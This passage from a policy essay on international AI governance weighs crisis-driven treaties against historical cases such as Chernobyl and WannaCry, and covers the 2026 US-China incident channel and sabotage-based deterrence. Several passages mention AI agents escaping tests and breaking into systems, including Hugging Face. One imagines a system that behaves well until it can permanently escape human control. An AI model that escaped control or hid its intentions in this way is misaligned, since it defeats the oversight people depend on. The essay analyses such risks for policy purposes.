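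Other countries aren't pushing hard either. Britain promised to regulate AI but then focused on attracting American investment. The EU has become more worried about competitiveness, and many poorer countries care most about access to the technology. Regulators everywhere have far less money than the companies they would regulate. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a forecast that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026, whereas Britain gave its AI safety institute £100 million for its first two years. Most regulators can't test a frontier model independently, so they depend on what its developer tells them.

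This is a fair account of what the two governments want, but the same reasoning may apply to the United States and the Soviet Union, which were also rivals that kept secrets from each other. In 1972 they still agreed to binding limits on their missiles, choosing limits that each could check by satellite, without inspectors. Rivalry makes a treaty harder, but it doesn't rule one out if both sides see a benefit and can check on each other.

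In March, Wilkinson and colleagues described AI as a peripheral concern to decision-makers, though they expected this to change within two years. It had changed by September, when about two thirds of the speakers at the UN General Assembly's annual debate raised AI. Governments still did not agree on any limits, which supports the view that interests are a bigger obstacle than ignorance. The agent escapes of the summer also give a small reason to doubt the rest of the argument. They alarmed people, yet the two leading powers have since agreed only on an arrangement for handling incidents. But those escapes did little damage, so they are weak evidence of what governments would do after a disaster.

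### How a crisis could make agreement possible

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a rare, highly visible shock that concentrates harm and attention. In normal times, a ministry or industry that would lose from a new rule can often delay it unnoticed. After a disaster, delay becomes embarrassing, and heads of government take over decisions that officials had been putting off. The effect fades as attention moves elsewhere and opponents regroup. Wilkinson and colleagues identify four factors that determine whether such a period produces lasting rules.

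Whether a crisis leads to an agreement depends partly on framing, or how people interpret the event. Suppose an AI agent disabled hospital networks in six countries. Ministers could describe the event as a faulty product, a crime, or a sign that nobody can reliably control such agents. The first description leads to a lawsuit and the second to a police investigation, while only the third gives states much reason to negotiate.

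Legitimate authority matters in an emergency because power goes to whoever can act at once. That person or agency can make decisions quickly if others accept its right to decide, but otherwise the response stalls. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to give the AI safety institutes formal crisis duties and the money to carry them out, because the institutes already have technical staff and access to some companies' models.

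Adopting an agreement after a crisis also depends on existing institutional routes, such as legal powers, emergency procedures and standing international forums. A crisis speeds up the use of these routes but rarely creates new ones. Finally, incentives have to align well enough for the rules to survive. A government may sign an agreement in a panic and lose interest a year later unless it gains from keeping its promise.

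Before a crisis, governments can name an agency, write a procedure or rehearse what they would tell the public. They have much less influence over incentives, which depend on whom the crisis hurts and who would profit from ignoring the new rules.

### What an off-the-shelf agreement needs

An off-the-shelf agreement is a text that states draft and discuss in advance so that they can adopt it quickly once they want to. Wilkinson and colleagues set three requirements for such an agreement.

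States should settle the core of the agreement before a crisis: what it covers, the main duties, the technical and political vocabulary, how they would carry the agreement out and, in general terms, how they would handle violations. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest informal talks in which officials can try out ideas without committing their governments, and they think the UN's Global Dialogue on AI could host these talks.

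The rest should be modular, so that states can pick the parts that fit the emergency. An attack on power grids and an AI-designed pathogen would involve different agencies and companies, and a text written for one might be useless for the other. States should also be able to amend the agreement later.

The third requirement is usable enforcement. Whoever carries out the agreement should be ready to rely on existing monitoring and enforcement arrangements, alone or alongside new ones, because an inspectorate that has been planned but not set up can't inspect anything in the first week.

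Wilkinson and colleagues advise states to agree on the key duties in advance, but they also say that drafting needs no immediate consensus on the most contentious questions, and that enforcement, cost-sharing and limits on sovereignty can wait until adoption. That could work for a duty to warn other states about an escaped system, where most of the content is uncontroversial. It works badly for a limit on training, because the contentious questions of how much computation to allow, who inspects, and what happens to a state that cheats make up nearly the whole agreement. A text prepared this way would probably be most complete on the points that states disagree about least.

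When diplomats can't agree on a clause, they partly get around the problem by writing the competing versions into the draft in square brackets. Leaders in a crisis would then have to choose between versions that lawyers had already checked, which is much quicker than writing a new clause.

MIRI's draft treaty is a finished text with a very detailed core, but it is far from ready to adopt. No government has negotiated it, and it relies on an inspectorate that nobody has set up. Its parts also depend on one another, as the training ceiling does on the research ban, which makes them hard to adopt separately. States could more easily adopt parts of the conditional treaty, such as its security audits, without the rest, but it has no legal text yet.

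### Chernobyl and the conventions of 1986

The best historical support for the argument is the response to the Chernobyl nuclear accident. A reactor at the plant, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. On 21 May the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that promotes and inspects civil nuclear energy, decided to convene experts to draft two treaties. Experts from 62 states met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August, according to the drafting record in the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The agency's member states adopted both treaties on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

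The convention on early notification entered into force on 27 October 1986, six months after the Chernobyl accident, and the convention on assistance on 26 February 1987, ten months after it (Watanabe, *Multilateral conventions*). By comparison, the Council of Europe's AI convention is still not in force after more than two years.

Earlier work explains much of this speed. In 1963, four Nordic countries signed an agreement with the IAEA on mutual help after radiation accidents, and in 1967 the agency circulated model agreements. It then published two sets of non-binding guidance, *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984) and *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985). So the agency's staff had drafts ready when the experts arrived in Vienna.

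According to the IAEA record, the American expert recalled at the final session that the United States had made a proposal on early notification and assistance in 1981, but that other states had not been ready to adopt such conventions until the previous few months. This is close to a controlled comparison, since the idea and the forum had existed for five years before the accident made states willing to adopt the conventions.

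The rules for joining also helped. A state could consent to the notification convention simply by signing it, if its own law allowed that, and the convention took effect thirty days after three states had consented.

### What the conventions require

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) imposes useful but modest duties. If an accident releases radioactive material that may reach another country and affect its safety, the state responsible must "forthwith notify" the countries at risk and the IAEA. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then promptly supply what it knows about the cause, the release and the likely spread. Every party must have a contact point that others can reach at any hour.

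The second treaty, the *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986), lets a state ask any other party for help. A party that receives a request must promptly decide whether it can help and on what terms, but it does not have to help. Parties also tell the IAEA in advance which experts and equipment they could send, as far as their means allow. A helper may ask for reimbursement. The state that asked for help should normally protect the helper's staff from arrest and lawsuits, though a party can opt out of that duty when it joins.

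Several delegates pointed out gaps at the time. The duty to notify covers only releases "that could be of radiological safety significance for another State", and nobody defined that phrase. The Dutch expert complained that the state where the accident happened would be the first to judge whether it was significant and whether it was likely to affect other states. He would have preferred a more objective test, under which an accident would count if it triggered a large emergency response outside the plant under the country's own rules. Italy wanted states to report every significant release, whether or not it seemed likely to cross a border, and would not join the consensus on scope.

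In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, but no government reported an accident. Later studies suggested that it came from the southern Urals, but Russia denied responsibility. The concentrations over Europe were harmless, so it is unclear whether the release met the threshold that would have required a government to report it.

The treaty's other large gap was nuclear weapons. Most states wanted it to cover every kind of nuclear accident, but until the day before the final session, the American expert had instructions to oppose any mention of weapons, open or implied. As a compromise, states "may" report other accidents under Article 3, and several nuclear powers promised to do so voluntarily. Even a few months after Chernobyl, military secrecy kept weapons out of the binding part. Governments would probably demand a similar exemption for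 military AI, and that exemption would matter more because a company may supply the same model to an army and to the public.

The conventions also contain no provisions on compensation for the victims of an accident. Luxembourg, which has a large French nuclear plant near its border, thought it was very unlikely to sign the assistance convention. Under that convention, a country that had caused an accident could send help to its neighbours and then bill them for it.

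Still, the Swedish expert was right to call the notification duty new, since no multilateral treaty had contained one like it. The convention now has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to OECD NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

But neither treaty limits what a state may build. States did not conclude a general treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994, eight years after Chernobyl, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports, without penalties. Countries with reactors accepted a duty to warn neighbours because it helped reassure the public, which they wanted to do so that they could keep their reactors running. One delegate told the September conference that the future of the nuclear industry was at stake (IAEA records), and the Italian expert thought it unwise to go on developing nuclear power without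 public support. A ceiling on AI training would hurt the industry it applied to, so Chernobyl is good evidence that a crisis can produce a warning treaty but much weaker evidence that one can produce a limit.

### The financial crisis of 2007-08

The financial crisis led to larger reforms but hardly any treaty law. It began with American mortgages in 2007 and became a worldwide emergency when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. Central banks and finance ministries lent to banks, guaranteed their debts and rescued some of them. In April 2009, the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, created the Financial Stability Board to watch for dangers across the financial system. In December 2010, the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and regulators, published Basel III, standards for how much capital and cash banks must hold.

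Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this success to four conditions that held at once: all the major economies suffered similar harm; experts understood how the trouble spread; central banks, finance ministries and the G20 already existed; and emergency powers let a few officials act quickly. The Board replaced a forum dating from 1999, and Basel III was the third version of a standard. Some of the new rules work automatically. Regulators score the largest banks on how much damage their failure would do, and a bank above a set score faces closer supervision and must hold extra capital.

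Neither the Board's charter nor Basel III is a binding agreement, though. The Board's charter states that it creates no legal rights or obligations, and the Basel Committee's charter states that the Committee's decisions have no legal force. Basel III binds a bank only after the bank's own country has written the standards into domestic law. Most major economies, including the United States, China, India and the EU, have done so for most of the package. They were also free to delay, and both the EU and the United States missed the January 2023 start date for the final part.

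For AI, this suggests that states could draft a common standard instead of a treaty and let each national regulator enforce it. The standard would not need ratification, which is a great advantage after a fast-onset crisis. However, bank regulators in 2008 already had the power to examine a bank's books and close it down. Few governments have similar powers over AI developers, so a standard published after an AI crisis would have to wait for national parliaments to grant them. Banks that ignore the standards may also be shut out of foreign markets, a threat that would not deter a government hoping to build superintelligence in secret.

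Poorer countries also had little say in the reforms, though they had suffered from a crisis they did not cause. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that the same could happen with AI. Smaller states therefore have a reason to help draft agreements now, even if they doubt that anyone will adopt them.

### WannaCry in 2017

The WannaCry attack is the case most like a fast-onset AI crisis, and it changed international law the least. In May 2017, the worm infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Wilkinson and colleagues report that it disrupted over a third of the trusts that run hospitals and other services in England's National Health Service, at a cost of £92 million, and cite an estimate of about $8 billion in damage worldwide. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

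Afterwards, Britain centralised its response to cyber emergencies and added cyberattacks to the remit of the government's central crisis unit. The National Cyber Security Centre, then only months old, gained authority because its staff were competent.

Internationally, Wilkinson and colleagues find "minimal" change and blame the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or a prepared procedure. They credit WannaCry with clarifying which targets states should regard as off-limits, such as hospitals, but it deserves little credit for this. A UN group of government experts had already agreed in 2015 on a voluntary norm against damaging critical infrastructure. In June 2017, a month after WannaCry, the next such group broke up without agreeing on a report because its members disagreed about how international law applies to cyberattacks. That same month, a more destructive worm, NotPetya, spread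 through the same weakness in Windows.

The failed talks seem to count against the theory, because states had a UN forum, a recent text and a fresh crisis that had hit most of the world, and still could not agree. WannaCry may have been too small, since a researcher stopped it within hours and most victims recovered. Or cyberattacks may divide governments in a way that reactor accidents don't, because many governments carry out cyberattacks themselves and want to keep doing so. If the second explanation is right, an AI-driven worm could do a great deal of damage without making a treaty more likely.

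### The Kigali Amendment

Wilkinson and colleagues' main example of an off-the-shelf text, the Kigali Amendment to the 1987 Montreal Protocol, does not concern a sudden crisis. The Protocol phases out gases that damage the ozone layer, and industry replaced many of them with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), used in refrigerators and air conditioners. HFCs don't harm the ozone layer, as UNEP's *Kigali* explains, but they can warm the climate thousands of times more strongly than carbon dioxide. Under the amendment, countries agreed to cut HFCs by more than 80% over about thirty years, with rich countries starting first.

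Wilkinson and colleagues write that a fully drafted, American-led amendment to the Montreal Protocol was ready years before states were willing to adopt it. They describe it as protecting the ozone layer, but its purpose is to protect the climate. The history is also more complicated than their account. According to IGSD (2016), an environmental policy institute, Micronesia and Mauritius, with Morocco, made the first proposal in 2009. The United States, Canada and Mexico soon submitted their own, and India and the EU later added others. EPA's *Recent International Developments under Montreal Protocol* describes the amendment as the result of years of negotiation. The 54 countries of the African group supported it in 2015, and delegates adopted it on 15 October 2016 after talking all night.

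States debated and rewrote the proposed text of the Kigali Amendment for seven years, and no emergency made them adopt it. After adoption, the amendment needed twenty ratifications, reached that number in November 2017, and entered into force on 1 January 2019, according to UNEP's *Kigali Story*. It took almost ten years to go from the first proposal to binding law, even though the treaty being amended, the Montreal Protocol, already had nearly universal membership and a working secretariat.

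The Kigali Amendment shows that early drafts are useful. The first proposals gave governments something definite to oppose, and their objections shaped a compromise that gave developing countries more time. This lesson applies to AI, but it implies regular negotiation. A text that diplomats wrote in 2027 and then set aside would probably be out of date by the time anyone needed it, starting with its computation figures.

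### What these cases can prove

Crises that led to agreements are easy to find because people remember them as turning points. Estimating how often crises lead to agreements would require listing crises without regard to what followed. That list would include the 2024 CrowdStrike failure, which led to no international agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues partly guard against selecting only successes by including COVID-19 as a failure, and they acknowledge that climate change has not produced adequate commitments either. But they have too few cases to show which of their conditions matter. The financial crisis met all of them, so it cannot show whether all were necessary or only one.

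The claim that international regimes have rarely come from foresight alone also needs qualifying. In 1967, states banned nuclear weapons in orbit before anyone had put one there, and in 1995 they banned blinding laser weapons before these had become common. Neither ban took away anything that powerful states badly wanted, whereas they plainly do want frontier AI. Still, these treaties show that states can act early when they have little to give up.

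The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty may support Wilkinson and colleagues' argument better than the cases they use. In August 1962, the United States and Britain proposed a draft treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Two months later, the two superpowers nearly went to war in the Cuban missile crisis. In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators settled a treaty similar to the 1962 draft in less than two weeks, and it entered into force that October. It placed a real limit on something the parties valued. The crisis was not the only cause, since people had been protesting against fallout for years and the governments had been negotiating since 1958. The treaty also left out underground tests because the parties could not agree on inspections, and testing continued underground for decades.

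In both the test ban and the Chernobyl conventions, states responded to a shock by accepting duties they had already discussed, but dropped or postponed whatever threatened their military programmes. They would probably treat an AI agreement drafted before a crisis the same way, so its drafters should make sure that the parts most likely to survive are useful on their own.

None of these treaties came quickly enough to help in the crisis that prompted it. Five months from accident to adoption is fast for diplomacy, but a fast-onset AI crisis would be over long before then. A prepared text might cut that to a few weeks, which would mostly help with the next crisis. During the first one, governments would have to rely on whatever was already working. Wilkinson and colleagues seem to recognise this, since they also recommend standing contacts between governments, technical means of shutting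 systems down, and crisis procedures that international organisations can start without waiting for a new treaty.

### A crisis with a disputed cause or unequal harm

Governments might disagree about who was responsible for an AI crisis, whereas everyone knew which reactor had exploded at Chernobyl in 1986. Suppose a worm running on a downloadable Chinese model shut down American hospitals. The United States might blame China for releasing the model, China would blame the criminals who used it, and a treaty restricting downloadable models would look to China like an American attempt to hold back a competitor. Now suppose an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into Chinese power companies' systems. China might suspect an intelligence operation, and the best evidence against that would be in the American company's own logs.

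Investigators need time to settle such questions, and political attention may not last that long. The United States formally blamed North Korea for WannaCry in December 2017, seven months after the attack. Wilkinson and colleagues list disputed origins and an obvious party to blame among the features that make a crisis least likely to lead to good rules. They recommend joint investigations, but their example is Britain and the EU jointly blaming Russia for a cyberattack. They also expect technical response teams to start among allies. A finding made only by allies would do little to persuade Beijing. For the United States and China to draw the same lesson from a crisis, the investigation would need some Chinese participation, agreed beforehand.

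Wilkinson and colleagues think crises offer the best chance of agreement when they hurt all the major powers alike. If a crisis badly damaged one power and spared another, the injured country might want strict limits while its rival saw a chance to move ahead. But Chernobyl suggests that equal harm isn't necessary. The Soviet Union suffered by far the most, and it supported the conventions. Its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, called for an international system for nuclear safety within three weeks of the explosion. It probably helped that the country responsible for the accident was also its main victim. If so, an AI accident that mainly hurt the country that caused it might lead to an agreement sooner than one that mainly hurt a rival.

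A crisis can also produce bad rules. Frightened governments may ban whatever caused the last accident, or give emergency powers to agencies that then keep them permanently. Wilkinson and colleagues want courts and legislatures to supervise such powers. Drafting the text in advance should also help, because lawyers can check it for potential abuses more carefully before a crisis than during one.

### If the first severe crisis is irreversible

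The most serious objection, which also underlies the case for early limits, is that some crises might leave nobody able to negotiate afterwards. Scholefield and colleagues cite leading experts who warn of the "marginalisation or extinction of humanity", whereas governments recovered from every crisis in Wilkinson and colleagues' paper.

A damaging but survivable accident may come before a fatal one and frighten governments into acting. The summer of 2026 shows that AI systems can misbehave in public without causing a catastrophe. But accidents may not come in order of size. A system capable of permanently escaping human control might behave well until it could succeed, giving no useful warning. Surviving a series of smaller accidents can also lead people to expect that they will survive the next one.

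Drafting an agreement now is worthwhile whichever view of the risk is right. People who want limits immediately need a text for governments to sign, and a text written for use after a crisis can be signed before one. People who expect a warning shot need a text even more. A government that doubts the whole danger loses little by taking part, because a draft doesn't bind it, and it gains some influence over rules that others might write without it. The work takes time from a few diplomats and technical experts.

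This reply justifies drafting agreements now, but not waiting for a crisis to adopt them. A draft doesn't make a catastrophe less likely until states put some of it into effect, and governments or companies that dislike limits could support years of drafting to avoid them. Anyone who thinks the first crisis could well be irreversible should therefore want states to adopt the less demanding parts as soon as those parts are ready. A duty to report escaped systems is an obvious candidate, because the 1986 conventions provide a model and most of the work could begin before states agree on a limit on computation.

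## The case for contacts and deterrence without binding limits

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed, without a treaty, to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. They announced it five days after their officials met to discuss it. People who think binding limits are impossible, premature or harmful tend to see arrangements like this as the realistic alternative, though for different reasons. The Trump administration wants no global rules on AI. Some security specialists would welcome rules eventually but think that rivals must get used to talking before they can accept binding obligations. Others rely on deterrence and expect a government to hold back from a reckless AI project if it knows that a rival would wreck it.

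### Why the US government opposes global rules

The administration's main concern is preserving the American lead. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, according to a UN scientific panel finding reported in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). A ceiling on computing power would therefore constrain the United States far more than China. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in September, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). If he is right, a treaty that slows both countries would mostly help China, which is behind.

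A treaty might also restrain the two countries unequally in practice. Journalists, shareholders and disgruntled employees watch American AI companies closely, so an American breach would probably leak, but a Chinese one might not.

The Trump administration sees little need for a treaty because it can deal with American companies directly. In a crisis that lasts days, officials could call the head of an American laboratory within the hour, whereas an international body would first have to convene. Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, the order sets up a classified process for designating certain frontier models and a voluntary scheme under which their developers give the government up to 30 days' access before release. It also directs the Treasury to create a clearinghouse where companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate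 fixes for software vulnerabilities, and it expressly rules out compulsory licensing.

Washington already limits Chinese AI without Beijing's consent by refusing to sell China the best chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get under licence was Nvidia's H200, and that China's own chipmakers were probably many years behind, according to the Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026).

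This position is coherent, but the domestic rules are too light to support it. The Hugging Face break-in happened less than six weeks after Trump signed the order. Access before release does little about a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. The administration could answer that it can tighten an executive order in a day, far faster than anyone can amend a treaty.

Whether it wants to is less clear, because news agencies disagree about what Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit on 19 November. He opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on White House pool reports. Turkey's state news agency reported the word as "globalist" instead of "robust", in Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye"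 karşı çıktı*. "Globalist" matches what he told the UN in September. Opposing only globalist regulation would leave room for strict American rules, while opposing any robust regulation would rule those out too.

Even strict American law also has little power over a developer in China. Bessent himself warned that attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models, and he called the American lead the best defence. Better models may well help American defenders find weaknesses first, but having them doesn't require a Chinese company to report an escape or protect against an accident in an American laboratory. If anything, the first serious loss of control is most likely to happen in the leading country, since it trains the most capable models.

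The chip controls also have a drawback. Bessent saw few Chinese orders for the H200, because China is trying to build its own supply. The more China succeeds, the less influence Washington will have over Chinese AI if it ever wants a limit.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 before December and discussed AI each time. Guardrails were on the agenda at their May meeting in Beijing, but The Next Web judged Trump's account of the talks to be a procedural signal rather than a policy.

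AI came up again in New York on 20 September, when Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, discussed it alongside trade (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Bessent reportedly concentrated on creating a channel for communicating about incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

Xi's state visit to Washington began three days later, and Trump did not expect it to produce any guardrails. On 24 September he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The same day, Xi said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as The Business Times reported in *‘Under human control’* (2026).

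Late on 25 September, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The dialogue's next exchange was due by November. China's State Council published nearly the same sentences a day later, but with "AI" in place of "SI"; ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The White House had said that the two sides agreed to use Trump's name for the technology, but apparently even the name was not settled. The American title is also misleading, because "SI" is the administration's word for AI in general and the dialogue is not specifically about systems that far exceed human ability.

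The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026). The memorandum may matter as much as the AI channel, since soldiers would be among the first to respond if either side mistook an AI incident for an attack.

Bessent explained the dialogue's purpose in a speech on 10 November, which Reuters covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted it to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, and confirmed that they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents. He also told his audience to have "no illusions" about the countries'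 differences.

Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened the limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the APEC summit (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump gave his APEC speech against regulation the same day. He told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). His position had moved somewhat since September, when he wanted no guardrails.

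On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on something more specific, that humans should take part in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview he gave a narrower version, under which AI must not act alone in "major military actions". The broad version would cover an automated system that shoots down incoming drones or blocks a cyberattack, where a human may be too slow to help. The narrow version would not restrict such systems but would rule out, for example, a missile strike that no officer had approved. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

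### Whether any of these promises bind

Even a modest document can be binding under international law, because its status depends on what the states intended, whatever they call it. In 1994, the International Court of Justice held that minutes signed by the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain were a binding agreement because they recorded commitments that both governments had accepted.

On AI, though, Washington and Beijing issued separate statements in September, and the summit ended "without a formal AI agreement" (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). Trump's remarks about undefined guardrails and Bessent's television account of the military understanding have even less legal weight. All the AI commitments the two countries made to each other in 2026 therefore look political. Even if a court treated the September statements as binding, they would oblige the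 two governments only to talk and set up a channel.

A political promise can still work if people carry it out, but there is little evidence of that here. Both governments promised an exchange in November. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said it would advance the dialogue, and Trump says he and Xi talked about AI there. But neither government appears to have announced a working session where officials compared testing methods or anything else.

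The channel is no clearer. To be useful in a fast-onset crisis, it would need people on duty at both ends, a rule about which incidents to report, and a duty to answer. Neither government appears to have published arrangements for any of these. Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody knew what kinds of incident would qualify or what notice each side would give, and Bessent's speech six weeks later added only the word "serious". If the channel is still mainly a line between two senior officials, as Yang described it, one will usually be at home or asleep when the other is at work, because Beijing is 13 hours ahead of Washington in winter.

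None of this is hard to fix. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and they could agree on the staffing and a short list of reportable incidents without limiting anyone's right to train a model.

### What China says it wants

China sounds more willing than the United States to accept international rules. It called its new dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). In Shenzhen, Xi again called for human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

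China has also been founding institutions. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it at a conference in Shanghai a year later, according to Tanner and colleagues. A Chinese state research academy also invited organisations worldwide to pool their resources for testing models. An agreement that founds an intergovernmental organisation is normally a treaty, so the Shanghai agreement may be more binding than anything Trump and Xi have said to each other. But Chinese officials describe the organisation as a platform for cooperation on innovation, and have not presented it as a body that would limit what its members build.

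The United States has its own group. In June, it and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of AI-driven growth. A country that chooses between the two groups is choosing a supplier more than a level of caution.

Trump's claim that China also wants to leave AI alone was partly right. Xi told APEC leaders that the digital economy and AI were "engines of innovation-driven growth" and urged wider adoption. China's most specific complaint about present arrangements is about American chip controls, which it wants loosened. A government can endorse the principle of human control without giving up any training runs.

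China would find inspection harder to accept. Its record on arms control partly supports Wilkinson and colleagues, who doubt that it would open its models to outsiders. In the negotiations on the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, China fought to make on-site inspections difficult to order, and the final text requires 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's council to approve each one. Yet under the treaty banning chemical weapons, China admits international inspectors to declared chemical plants, under agreed rules that protect commercial secrets. China might accept similar inspections of data centres, but it probably would not give inspectors access to the models themselves.

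An incident channel avoids the problem because each side reveals only what it chooses to report. That helps explain why both governments could accept one in September. It also means neither would learn about an incident the other wanted to hide.

### A habit of talking

Kelly and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, a research non-profit, argue that Washington and Beijing need to start talking regularly before the first AI crisis. On this view, two governments that have never discussed AI with each other cannot write a sensible duty to report incidents, since they don't yet agree on what an incident is. Regular contact would give them a shared vocabulary and the names of people to call. It might also produce a few small successes that make larger promises less frightening.

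Analysts who spoke to ABC News after the September summit mostly expected this kind of progress. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but that their competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

The Cold War hotline is good evidence for starting with small measures. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct line in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and had it working by the end of August. It was a teleprinter link, and its operators sent test messages every hour. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, by mistake, and the United States sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow where the aircraft were going and why, before anyone there could misread the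 flights.

In 1971, eight years after setting up their hotline, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted the first legal duty to use it for accidents. They agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. In 1987, 24 years after the hotline, they agreed to open centres that would exchange such notices around the clock. The same sequence would be fast enough for AI if AI remains manageable for that long, but too slow if loss of control occurs within five years.

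The record of contacts between the United States and China is less encouraging. When an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan in April 2001, American diplomats struggled for hours to reach anyone in authority. In February 2023, after the United States had shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two ministries had a telephone link for such occasions. Chinese officials have often treated contact as something to withhold from a country that has behaved badly, while American officials consider it most necessary at those times.

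Talks on AI can also stop before they produce results. American and Chinese officials held their first government dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed before President Biden left office. Biden and Xi did affirm in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and two years later Trump and Xi reportedly extended the idea to other major military action. This progress has been slow, and there is still no published way to check compliance.

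A supporter of contacts could reply that a legal duty doesn't make anyone answer the telephone either. Binding rules on nuclear accidents did not get Russia to explain the ruthenium cloud of 2017. The line to Moscow became reliable through practice, which requires no treaty. This seems right, but a legal duty does make silence easier to interpret. If China is bound to answer within two hours and doesn't, its silence is a breach, and officials in Washington can treat it as a warning sign. Without that duty, they have to guess whether the silence signals anger, confusion or guilt.

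Contacts between leaders are also fragile. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", which gives little assurance about relations under the next president. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press in September that the emphasis on working-level contact looked like an effort to make the stability more durable. A staffed channel with written procedures would be good evidence that he is right.

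Even with goodwill and practice, a government can use the channel to pass on only what it knows. OpenAI's staff took nine days to connect the break-in at Hugging Face with their own agents. If those agents had entered a Chinese ministry instead, and Beijing had called Washington on the second day, an honest American official would have said that he knew of no American operation and could not explain the attack. That answer would have sounded like a lie to a suspicious listener. A useful channel therefore depends on each government requiring its own companies to report escapes quickly, but the US executive order leaves even access to unreleased models voluntary.

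### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out the best-known alternative to both treaties and talks in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). Hendrycks directs the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time.

Suppose a country starts a project to fully automate AI research, so that each generation of AI quickly builds a better one. Its rivals have reason to fear that the country might dominate them if the project succeeds, or that everyone might suffer if the country loses control of the AI. So they would try to stop the project, probably by spying and cyberattacks at first and, if those failed, by striking power plants or data centres. Large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage. A government that foresees this has little to gain from racing to build superintelligence,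 so it holds back.

Hendrycks and his co-authors call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think the leading powers are already in it, whether or not they have adopted it as a policy. They want governments to make the situation safer by setting out which provocations would lead to which responses, building data centres far from cities, and making it easier for rivals to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one. They also want states to keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists, which would take some cooperation.

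Deterrence is attractive because it needs no ratification or laboratory inspections. It also doesn't depend on trust, so it could restrain a government that would cheat on a treaty. Even if Trump and Xi both rejected every proposed rule, each might still hesitate to start a project that the other would sabotage.

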